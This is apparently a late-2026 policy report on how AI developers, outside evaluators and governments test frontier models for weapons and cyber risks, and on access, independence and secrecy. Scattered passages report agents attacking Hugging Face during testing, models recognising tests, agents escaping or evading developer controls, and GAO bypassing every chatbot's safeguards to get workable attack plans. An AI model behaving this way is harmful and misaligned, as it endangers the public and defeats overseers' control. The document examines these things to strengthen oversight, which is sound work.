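CB-1 depends heavily on the word "significantly", which has no agreed meaning. Raising a novice's chance of success from 1% to 3% adds only two percentage points but triples the number of successes. Raising it from 40% to 50% adds ten points but increases the number of successes by only a quarter. Whether an increase counts as significant also depends on what the model is compared with. A model may help a novice much more than a search engine does, but no more than a model released for download last year.

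Boulanin and colleagues report that the Frontier Model Forum has discussed this difficulty in its briefs on biological testing without setting a numerical threshold. Its members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, so the companies that most need a definition have not been able to agree on one. They have good reason to avoid a fixed threshold, since it would suggest that the measurement is precise and might lead a company to ignore a result just below it.

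Even an agreed number would be expensive to test. Suppose developers called a doubling of a novice's chance of success "significant". In Hong and colleagues' trial, 6.6% of the group without AI completed the core tasks. To have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from *p*₁ = 6.6% to *p*₂ = 13.2%, a similar trial would need roughly

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)² ≈ 317

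people in each group. That is more than 630 novices, four times as many as took part, each with up to eight weeks in a laboratory. Anthropic released several major models in 2026 alone, so it could not run such a trial for each of them. It has to rely on cheaper tests and judgement, and then "significantly" means whatever the people making the decision think it means.

### The promise to pause

A threshold matters most if crossing it requires the developer to make a sacrifice. Anthropic's earlier policies committed it to stop training or releasing a model if it could not put the required safeguards in place. Version 3.0 of the policy replaced that commitment in February 2026. Anthropic would no longer pause in such a case if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The new version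 also gives less weight to pass-or-fail thresholds and more to an overall assessment of risk, according to *Section 2*. Anthropic now publishes regular risk reports that cover all its models.

Anthropic justifies the change with its argument against pausing alone. OpenAI's framework similarly allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. The argument is strongest when a rival is close behind and would not pause too. But in a close race every company can make this argument, including the one with the weakest safeguards, and then none of them pauses. An unconditional promise to pause was valuable partly because it did not depend on the company's own estimate of its lead.

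Both companies paused some training or testing in the summer of 2026. So a company may stop without a binding promise, at least for a few weeks after a public accident. It is unknown whether either would give up a profitable model for a year.

### Secrets and claims that nobody can check

Much of the evidence behind these decisions is not public. Developers argue that the details are information hazards, and for some details they are clearly right. An attacker could use a list of the steps at which a model helped most with a virus, or a prompt that defeats the safeguards. OpenAI told the software's maintainers about the two unknown V8 flaws first, which is normal practice because attackers could use the flaws until somebody fixes them.

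Other details are much less risky to publish. An attacker learns almost nothing from the number of test questions, the model version, the margin of error or human experts' scores. An attacker could use a high score to choose a model, but companies already advertise their models' scientific abilities. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) was published with redactions and includes a section on their scope. Readers of a redacted page cannot tell whether the missing text contains dangerous instructions or a weak argument. The report also includes Claude's review of its misalignment assessment, which can hardly be considered independent because Claude is Anthropic's own model.

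Some gaps in developers' testing are unrelated to secrecy. In *GPT 5.5* (2026), Mowshowitz called OpenAI's system card for that model "stingy" and doubted that its tests would have detected a new dangerous ability. He suggested that all the leading companies run every test that any of them runs. This would make it harder for a company to choose only flattering tests and would give readers comparable scores. However, the companies would have to share their private question sets with competitors or with a third party they all trust.

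The amount of detail a developer gives can vary widely within a single decision, as it did with Anthropic's Opus 5.5. On AI research, the company reported that the model scored 55.8% on an internal engineering test and said that a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%. Readers may disagree with the 85%, but they can see how far below it the model scored. For CB-2, Anthropic's public summary describes weaknesses but gives no comparable figure, so readers have to trust the company most on the decision with the most at stake. Such a figure might be impossible to produce for something like originality in weapons research.

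### A standard for reporting

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed a compromise in *STREAM* (2025), a standard for reporting benchmark results on chemical and biological risks. They consulted 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies, and wrote a three-page template for developers to fill in. Under the standard, developers should report what threat a test is relevant to, how the testers built and scored it, which version of the model they used and how they elicited its best performance. Developers should also report the uncertainty in the score, a human baseline, and how the result affected the company's conclusion.

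A developer can provide nearly all of this without publishing a dangerous question. The most useful item may be a statement of what result would have changed the company's mind. A company that has to write this down will find it harder to explain away a high score afterwards.

Company reports from 2025 had clear gaps by this standard, such as the missing confidence intervals and human baseline in the three reports compared earlier. Both omissions are easy to fix, so a template would probably help. No comparable public study seems to cover system cards from the second half of 2026.

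STREAM would have helped less with the CB-2 decision because it covers benchmarks, and that decision depended largely on experts who worked with the model and judged its ideas. An equivalent standard for red-teaming would need to require companies to report who the experts were, how long they spent, what they tried and whether they disagreed. Companies could publish most of that too. But a reporting standard can't show whether a company invented a number or left out a test, so someone outside the company still has to see the original records.

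### Small firms, open models and Chinese developers

Few companies can afford the testing that OpenAI and Anthropic do. The Future of Life Institute's July 2025 comparison of seven companies found substantive testing for large-scale dangers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, but not at Meta, xAI, Zhipu AI or DeepSeek. That comparison is more than a year old, and some of these companies may have improved since.

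A small developer doesn't necessarily need the full programme. Even Anthropic used only automated tests to assess Haiku 5.5 for chemical and biological risks, because the model was well behind its best ones. The same reasoning would apply to a start-up with a less capable model, provided it runs enough tests to confirm this. Reflection AI ran such tests on Beam in 2026 and published the results, including those on which Beam did worryingly well. A small firm can therefore report in reasonable detail, at least if it can obtain the private question sets.

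The developer of a downloadable model needs stricter tests in one respect, since anyone can train the model's refusals away. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models for download in 2025, its researchers trained a version to be as capable as possible at biology and cyberattacks, as a determined attacker might. Even then, it did worse than OpenAI's o3, which the company had rated below its "High" level. This is the right kind of test, but it takes skilled staff and a lot of computing power. A company also can't recall model files once it has published them, whereas Anthropic could loosen Fable 5's filters in August and can still tighten them again.

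For Chinese models released in 2026, much of the public evidence on security comes from outside testers. UK AISI measured the cyber skills of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Anthropic included DeepSeek V4-Pro, GLM-5.3 and Qwen 3.8 in a published comparison of how well models resist hidden malicious instructions. Outsiders can test downloadable models like these without the developer's permission, and the developer cannot edit the results. But they normally start after the release, too late for a bad result to prevent it. Readers may also suspect an American competitor of bias when it reports a low score, as they would a developer that reports a high score for its own model.

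Chinese developers may also test more than they publish, or publish it only in Chinese. Chinese law requires security assessments of public chatbots, but these have mostly covered forbidden content. In 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute that trains its own models, published a risk framework with Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing. The laboratory used the framework to test a range of released Chinese and foreign models, and could not rule out that most of them had passed its early-warning line for biological and chemical risks. This work shows that the expertise exists in China, but it does not oblige any company to test its models before release.

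If the four-to-seven-month delay that UK AISI measured held for Astra, a downloadable model with equal cyber skills would appear between January and April 2027. Its developer would face the same decision that OpenAI faced in September, but could not restrict the strongest functions to approved defenders.

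## Independent experts: access, independence and legal protection

How far readers can trust an outside tester depends on who pays for the work, who chooses the question and who decides what to publish.

### Who pays, who asks and who publishes

The virologists and chemists a developer hires for its red teams have the least independence, because the developer pays them, writes their instructions and usually publishes only a summary of their findings.

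Specialist evaluators test models as their main work. METR concentrates on autonomous abilities, Apollo Research on deception and SecureBio on biological risk. They generally choose their own methods and write their own reports, though the developer decides what they can see and often reads the report first. Some have their own funding; METR, a non-profit, raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. But a specialist can find itself reviewing its own work. *SecureBio*, an online summary of the organisation's role, describes several automated tests that the organisation helped to build for Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview. SecureBio is now reviewing Anthropic's latest chapter on chemical and biological risk, which may rest partly on similar tests.

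University researchers choose their own questions and don't need a company's permission to publish. Payne had this freedom when he designed his nuclear crisis games, but he had to use models that were already on the market. Independent researchers who have no agreement with a company are equally free, but they usually have no salary for the work and no university lawyers to help them.

In its *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems*, the think tank IAPS advised the US standards institute that outside testers should have sufficient access, independence, expertise and resources. In practice, the testers freest to publish tend to have the least access, because companies share secrets only in return for some control over what testers publish.

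### What METR corrected

METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that deals with automated AI research. It found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the survey evidence was weak. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report, and wrote a second review that accounted for the planned changes. It published both reviews in May and advised readers to use the original, because it assessed the report as first written.

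According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic had shown METR the draft of an internal review and five passages missing from the public report, and had answered more than two dozen questions. Someone who read only the public report might have suspected that the argument was weak, but could not have ruled out that the redacted passages contained better evidence.

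However, the correction came about three months after the report, and AI research is only indirectly relevant to weapons. SecureBio has reviewed the chemical and biological section of the same report, and Homeland Security Newswire's *OUR PICKS* lists this as the first external review of its kind. Such reviews are not yet routine. Before releasing Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gave outsiders a near-final version to assess for risks such as autonomy, but it disclosed no outside assessment of its conclusions on chemical and biological weapons.

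### What each level of access permits

The table lists the main kinds of access, from an ordinary user's account to the model's weights.

| Access | What a tester can conclude | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Whether the product gives this tester harmful help | What the model could do without safeguards |
| Version without safeguards | What the model can do, if elicitation is good | How well the safeguards hold |
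| Written reasoning | Whether the model wrote that it suspected a test or planned to deceive | Anything the model did not write down |
| Staff and internal documents | Whether the evidence supports the developer's claims | Whatever the developer did not record or show |
| Model weights | Whether further training or changes to internal activity reveal hidden abilities | How the company monitors and uses the model |

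*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper and colleagues, 2024) argues that testers who can only send requests to a model will miss failures that they could find by training it further or studying its internal activity. METR's predecessor, ARC Evals, faced this limit in 2023, when it tested early versions of GPT-4 but could not train them. It said that to judge the model reliably, it would need to do its own training and test the final version.

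Developers rarely let the weights of their best models leave their own computers, because anyone who stole a copy would have the whole product. A company can instead run outside testers' analyses on its own machines and return the results, which gives the testers most of the benefit of having the weights.

A tester with complete access to the weights would still learn nothing about how the company behaves. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing the final version shortly before release is insufficient. A model can do damage inside the company long before then, the danger depends on monitoring and procedures as much as on the model, and models may recognise the test. Apollo offers embedded evaluation itself, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the attack on Hugging Face supports it. The agents attacked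 during internal testing, so examining the version OpenAI later sold could not have prevented it.

Internal documents and interviews can give outside experts some of the information they otherwise lack. For a 2025 pilot review, Anthropic gave METR unredacted internal material, answered its questions in writing and let it interview key employees. METR could then compare the company's claims with what its staff knew.

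Short testing periods limit what testers can do with their access. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week with a new model, compared with six months for GPT-4. METR had ten business days with Opus 5.5, which was enough to run existing tests but far too little to build a new one, since UK AISI needed five months to build its "Zero Energy" range.

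### Why outsiders stay away

A researcher who sends a chatbot a hundred questions about nerve agents looks just like an attacker. Terms of service commonly forbid users to get around safeguards, so the company may close the researcher's account and could in principle sue. Losing the account is the more realistic threat, and it can end a project if the researcher's earlier results depended on that model. Cautious researchers may choose another subject, and no one will record how many tests are lost this way.

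Confidentiality agreements give outside experts access but can keep their findings from the public. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* cites an October 2026 Reuters report that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because the companies feared leaks of trade secrets. Safety evidence often includes trade secrets. For example, how a company trained a model may explain why the model deceives people.

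Employees can also become reluctant to talk. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees that autumn for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were actually dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, and outsiders can't tell who is right. But one of the two said former colleagues were now afraid to speak, which would harm an interview programme whatever the reason for the dismissals.

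Financial ties to a developer can also compromise an evaluator's independence. Anthropic directly pays Accenture, a consulting firm and the first embedded evaluator it named. The two companies have also run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence among the company's criteria and says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in Anthropic. Accenture has yearly revenue of about $70 billion and would survive losing one client, but the people who run the joint business would still have a reason to avoid an embarrassing report.

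Specialists are also scarce. Mueller and Donoughe (2026) report in *SecureBio AI* that the organisation's AI team tripled in 2025, yet large developers still rely on very few people for the hardest judgements. Only three experts gave feedback on how much Mythos 5.1 could help with chemical weapons. Even fewer specialists are available to test models for nuclear risks, because a security clearance may bar the people who know most from using that knowledge in a test.

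### Safe harbour, vetted access and pooled funding

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed a remedy for the first of these obstacles, the terms of service, in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). Companies would promise not to sue people or close their accounts for testing models in good faith and reporting weaknesses responsibly. An attacker could claim to be a researcher, but the proposal would reduce this risk by letting universities or other independent bodies vet applicants, and by protecting only those who follow the rules on disclosure.

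A company's promise does not bind prosecutors, or third parties whose computers a test damages. American researchers also sought an exemption from the copyright rules against breaking digital locks. The US Copyright Office rejected the request in October 2024, largely because it thought the researchers' difficulties came from the platforms' own restrictions. That reasoning makes the companies' promises more important.

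Participants at the December 2024 workshop that CSET organised considered whether making developers liable for harm would lead them to test more thoroughly, although the harm is hard to quantify. But a company that expects lawsuits may prefer not to have an unflattering outside report in its files. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general cited the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR had helped to document that attack, and if such reports become evidence in court, companies will probably want more control over future ones.

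Vetted access means that a company checks named people before admitting them, often to its own premises. Companies reasonably worry that these people will leak sensitive information or have it stolen. METR had two notable security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models in the first and probed METR's systems in the second, though METR believes no sensitive information was taken.

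Developers already take much larger risks of this kind for commercial reasons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports, citing Anthropic's own risk report, that from May 2025 to April 2026 roughly 50,000 people who rated Claude's answers used it without the classifiers that block help with biological weapons, averaging about 2,660 exchanges each. If each person with special access had a 1 in 1,000 chance of misusing it, the chance of at least one person doing so would be about 0.6% with six evaluators and nearly 100% with 50,000 contractors. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the contractors saw only the model's answers while an embedded evaluator may see internal documents, but it weakens the argument that a company can't let a handful of vetted biologists test without filters.

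Pooled funding would stop an evaluator's income from depending on whether the company is satisfied. Companies or governments would pay into a common fund, and an independent body would assign the evaluators. The best evidence for this approach comes from an experiment by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had chosen and paid their own environmental auditors. The researchers assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central pool and rechecked part of their work. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories then polluted less.

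However, an expert's opinion that a model lacks originality in weapons research can't easily be rechecked, unlike a smoke measurement, which a second inspector can repeat. The fund would also need to be large. The Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund started in 2023 with just over $10 million from developers and philanthropists, a seventh of what METR alone raised in half a year. If developers supplied most of the money, evaluators might avoid offending the industry as a whole even when they no longer feared a particular company.

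### What became of the promises

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to embed independent evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. By mid-October six METR employees had Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. NDTV reports that they can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute publicly without revealing the redacted content.

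Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, with METR in the highest and SecureBio in the lowest, where evaluators investigate a narrow subject and need approval to publish. SecureBio is reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of the August risk report, and Anthropic has said it will consider widening SecureBio's rights afterwards. So the evaluator whose work bears most directly on weapons currently has the weakest right to publish. Some caution is understandable because details about pathogens can be dangerous, but redactions could protect those details without giving Anthropic a veto over the conclusion.

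OpenAI moved more slowly and promised its evaluators less. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert their alignment or the controls on them. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for its results. Goodfire, which studies models' internal activity, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers.

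The terms differ between evaluators. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out one agreement in unusual detail:

- Transluce's staff get six weeks from early December, with raw written reasoning, selected internal tests and at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally.
- OpenAI must approve the staff. It pays for computing but not for their work.
- OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, and Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models.
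- The complete report goes to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

The committee will therefore learn things that the public won't. Transluce may disclose which requests for access OpenAI refused, and whether the redactions affected its conclusions. It also says that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat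 Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of evaluators but concluded that the pilot did not meet Altman's pledge. That conclusion is hard to dispute on the published terms, which bar Apollo from publishing what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently.

### Audits that somebody else requires

Either company could end these arrangements. In the White House accord of 29 September, signatories agreed to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, but this commitment is only slightly stronger because it is also voluntary. OpenAI cites its pilot as support for the commitment, although the pilot does not test whether a model can help someone make a weapon.

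The safety chapter of the EU Code of Practice goes further by requiring signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test their models, unless a model is similarly safe to one they have already assessed or they searched early and found nobody qualified. Because so few specialists are available, the second exception could apply often. After release, signatories must also give enough outside evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, such as not endangering public safety, and can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. This amounts to a safe harbour only for evaluators whom the company has accepted.

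American states have concentrated on audits. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. State laws on advanced AI, such as California's SB 53 of 2025, mainly require developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. An auditor who checks only that duty would not assess whether the framework is any good. OpenAI could pass such an audit without testing for persuasion, since it no longer tracks that risk. The 2025 text of California's AB 1405 would create a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct, but would not require any developer to hire an auditor.

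| Measure | Position in early December 2026 | Does it cover tests for weapons or cyberattacks? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | METR at work since October, SecureBio reviewing one chapter | Partly, mainly through review of Anthropic's evidence |
| OpenAI's pilot | Agreements signed, Transluce due to start | No, it covers alignment and monitoring |
| White House accord | Signed, voluntary | Companies can choose |
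| EU Code of Practice | Applies to companies that signed | Yes, along with manipulation and loss of control |
| Illinois SB 315 | First audits due in 2028 | Probably only as far as the developer's framework does |
| California AB 1405 | No audits required | No, it concerns auditors' conduct |

OpenAI's pilot could still reduce one danger to peace and security, which is that an agent might evade its developer's controls and attack a foreign government's network. But Transluce's six weeks run into January and Apollo's four months run into the spring, so neither could have finished by December. Outside testing for misuse by people still consists mostly of short assignments before release, and a developer not covered by the EU Code can decide each time whether to arrange one.

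## Government testing and cooperation between states

Governments have secret knowledge of weapons that companies are not allowed to see, as well as intelligence about the people who might want such weapons. An agency may know that a particular group has the money and materials but is stuck on a single step. Testers can build a much better threat model from that information than from imagining a novice. Officials with security clearances can also discuss such details with colleagues in other agencies.

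Government testers can be independent of a developer and still not be neutral. Their state may want its companies to beat foreign rivals, or may want a dangerous AI capability for itself.

### Two institutes that cannot compel anyone

The British government founded UK AISI as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and gave it its present name in February 2025. It is part of the science and technology ministry and works with the NCSC, a part of the intelligence agency GCHQ with knowledge of how real attackers operate. UK AISI isn't a regulator. It can't require developers to provide a model, and they decide whether to release it. The institute builds many of its own tests, including its cyber ranges, and publishes results with the models' names, including unflattering results such as Astra's attacks on out-of-scope software. It depends on developers' goodwill for access. No developer appears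 to have withdrawn access after a bad result, but the possibility gives companies some influence over the institute.

CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute and signed its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. It added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models. Developers often give it versions of their models with reduced or no safeguards. Experts from across the government can take part in the tests and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. The agreements also allow tests in classified environments, where a weapons specialist could use secret questions without sending them to a company.

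It is hard to judge the quality of the work from the count of 40 evaluations, since one evaluation could be an afternoon with an automated benchmark or a month with nuclear physicists. In one encouraging public example, OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had combined two previously unknown weaknesses in its ChatGPT Agent into an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses within one business day.

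CAISI has a small budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. The institute is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, because the president ordered agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

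### What CAISI stopped publishing

On 9 June 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported, citing unnamed sources, that Trump administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models. The pause was to last while the government carried out a new executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The instruction isn't public, but later events fit the *Journal*'s account. In August, members of Congress began asking why CAISI's reports had stopped, and in November the Associated Press found that they had not resumed.

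In October, however, CAISI issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which an AI agent escapes its limits during training or testing, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. It wrote them with the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign communications and protects sensitive government networks, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

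In the same month, Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions developed with CAISI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale tested roughly 30 models on it. They answered about half the questions correctly, and the best model reached about 67%. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could serve a harmful purpose, and they did not refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low.

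CAISI still publishes guidance and helps to make tests, but it no longer tells the public how particular new models performed. Those results were the most useful thing it published for anyone checking a developer's own account.

The pause also has opponents in the president's party. On 26 June, Senator Budd's office (2026) released a letter in which the Republican Ted Budd asked the White House to let CAISI publish as much of its research as possible. He argued that open results help other researchers and praised CAISI for exposing weaknesses in Chinese models. In September 2025, for example, CAISI reported that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than leading American ones to follow malicious instructions.

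That second argument is a problem for an institute that wants other countries to trust it. If a government publishes the faults of a rival country's models but not those of its own companies' models, its figures can all be accurate and still give a skewed picture. However, anyone can repeat the DeepSeek tests, because the models are available for download.

CAISI's independence at home is also in doubt. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that politicians could soften or suppress findings, while others think the arrangement might bring CAISI more attention and money. Nobody has shown that the White House changed a result, but because the results are unpublished, outsiders could not tell if it had. Putting CAISI into law would make its position more secure, and a House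 committee advanced a bill to do so in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

### What Executive Order 14409 provides for

President Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary process for models with advanced hacking abilities.

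The Treasury, the NSA and CISA build classified benchmarks of cyber skill and set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask the government whether a model in development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government jointly choose these partners, who are supposed to include operators of critical infrastructure. Those operators could use the model to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems before attackers get a similar model.

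The 30-day period in the order comes before a model's release to trusted partners, not before its public release as some press accounts have said, so the government may see a model well before the public does. The order also states that it does not authorise any compulsory licence or clearance. It covers only cyber abilities, so a model that could help someone make a nerve agent but was poor at hacking would not qualify.

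Thirty days is a reasonable time for running tests that already exist. GPT-6 Astra's median run on UK AISI's hardest range took 42.6 hours, so a tester could fit in about 17 such runs one after another, and many more in parallel. Thirty days is too short to build new tests, as were METR's ten days with Opus 5.5. The government therefore needs to have its tests ready before the model arrives, which is an argument for permanent staff.

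### One official sets the standard and applies it

The director of the NSA determines what counts as a covered frontier model, after consulting other officials. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the same person sets the threshold and decides whether a model meets it, and that no outsider can catch a mistake. The government would never ask to see some dangerous models if the threshold were too high, and companies would hand over models unnecessarily if it were too low.

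This objection mostly holds, although the order's wording is less clear than the objection implies. Three agencies share the work on the benchmarks, and "such a determination" could refer to the threshold, the verdict on a given model, or both. But the officials the director consults cannot overrule the director under any of these readings.

The Federation of American Scientists proposes that research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and MITRE check the evaluations. The government funds these centres under contracts that restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI companies for money. They also already have secure buildings and staff with security clearances. The agencies would still make the final decision. This arrangement would help with technical errors but less with political pressure, because the Defense Department sponsors the centres and also includes the NSA.

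It also recommends that NIST publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. A bank that gets an advanced hacking model weeks before its competitors has an advantage over them, and those competitors currently cannot find out why the government and the developer chose that bank.

### A framework that outsiders can't read

The administration finished the voluntary framework by its deadline of 1 August. A White House official confirmed this two days later but did not explain which measures the government would use or how it would report the results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The administration had still not published the framework on 10 September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

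Protect Democracy, a non-profit organisation, asked for the text in August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. According to Allen (2026) in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, the organisation complains that the executive branch now influences which companies can release a model and which customers get it first, without any law passed by Congress. The order's voluntary terms weaken that claim, but a company that sells to the government may find it hard to refuse.

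The two sides reached an agreement in September about what the government would produce, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. On 30 October the government withheld everything. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) lists what it had found:

- the framework itself, seven pages dated 31 July
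- a seven-page draft of an executive order on AI security
- 28 emails and letters, 46 pages in all, that tell AI companies which trusted partners may use a covered model before its release

The earliest of the 28 messages on the list dates from 25 June, five weeks before the framework, so officials were approving partners before they had finished the rules. The list also shows that the government has treated at least one model as covered, but does not identify it. No public version of the framework appears to have come out by early December 2026.

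### The case for secrecy

Government testers have good reasons to keep their test questions secret. A model may learn the answers to any test that circulates widely, and Scale AI kept DualChem's data private to prevent this. A benchmark based on secret knowledge of real networks would also show attackers where to look. The government argues that disclosing the framework could cause "grave damage to national security", and that the trusted partners come from companies' confidential customer lists. Brianna Rosen, a research director at IAPS, which favours independent testing, called the order's classified benchmarks, its process for identifying covered models and its closer coordination with industry important steps toward managing the risks more systematically.

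A detailed report on how an AI model broke into a network could help someone repeat the attack. Critics sometimes compare AI with cars, since the US government crash-tests new cars and publishes the results, but the comparison is only partly fair because those results don't help anyone cause an accident.

But these reasons apply to test questions and technical findings much more than to procedure. An examination board can keep its questions secret and still publish the syllabus, the pass mark and the rules for appeals. The government could similarly disclose which companies take part, what happens after a worrying result and how a partner qualifies. When a White House spokesperson defended withholding even unclassified material in September, the response stated a policy more than a reason: "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", as quoted in TechRadar's *Federal agencies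 sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*.

Another US government agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), has published a dangerous finding carefully. GAO, which investigates for Congress, secretly tested Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* reports that the testers got past every model's safeguards and, in under 12 hours, had attack plans that outside experts judged workable. GAO published its conclusions in November but left out the prompts, the technical details and the name of the model behind each plan.

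The result proves that the safeguards failed, since one success per model is enough to show this. It doesn't measure uplift, because GAO ran only one test on each model and had no comparison group using only a search engine. Because the names are hidden, readers also can't tell which company has the most to fix. Even so, the public learned more from GAO's four small tests than from anything CAISI has released on American models since June.

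### Mandatory review and other testers

On 10 November two members of the House of Representatives, a Democrat and a Republican, introduced a bill that would make government review compulsory. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the NSA access to covered models before release, along with information about their training and safety tests. The review would cover cyberattacks and chemical, biological and radiological weapons, and would last 30 days but could be extended once by another 30. A developer would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations, but could release the model if the agency missed its deadline.

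Josh Gottheimer, the bill's Democratic sponsor, argues that private testers lack the capacity and clearances to replace the government. He is right about clearances, but his claim about capacity is less obvious given CAISI's budget, though the NSA has far greater resources. The bill would make the tests mandatory and cover the weapons that the order leaves out. It would also give more power to an agency that the order's critics say already has too little outside scrutiny. If Congress does not pass the bill by early January 2027, when the current session ends, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

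The White House is relying on companies to arrange their own checks. At a meeting on 3 December, six companies that had signed its September accord agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). It is unclear how such audits would fit with the government's own tests. New York launched a state testing programme in November with more than 80 scientists, but they can study only what companies make public, according to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*, and will have no early access to unreleased models.

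### Testing an ability that the state may want

The NSA defends networks, but it also breaks into foreign ones to collect intelligence, and the two tasks can conflict. For years the agency used a tool called EternalBlue to exploit a flaw in Microsoft Windows that it had not reported to Microsoft. Somebody stole the tool, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it in April 2017. A month later the WannaCry attack, which the American and British governments blamed on North Korea, used it to disable computers in about 150 countries, including many in British hospitals. Microsoft had released a patch by then, but many organisations had not installed it.

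A government with early access to an AI model that finds unknown software flaws could report each flaw to the software's maker or keep it for spying. The order favours defence, since it sets up a clearinghouse to find vulnerabilities and distribute repairs. It also allows for restrictions on how the government uses a model that a developer hands over. Nobody has published the framework, so foreigners cannot know whether it contains a rule against offensive use.

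National security and international peace also require somewhat different tests. An American agency naturally measures whether a model could damage American networks and whether an enemy could use it. Someone concerned with peace would also ask what the model could do to countries with weaker defences, and what the United States might do with it. Early access for trusted partners has a similar bias. Once American banks have repaired a flaw, attackers can study the repair to identify the flaw, then use it against hospitals abroad that have not installed the repair.

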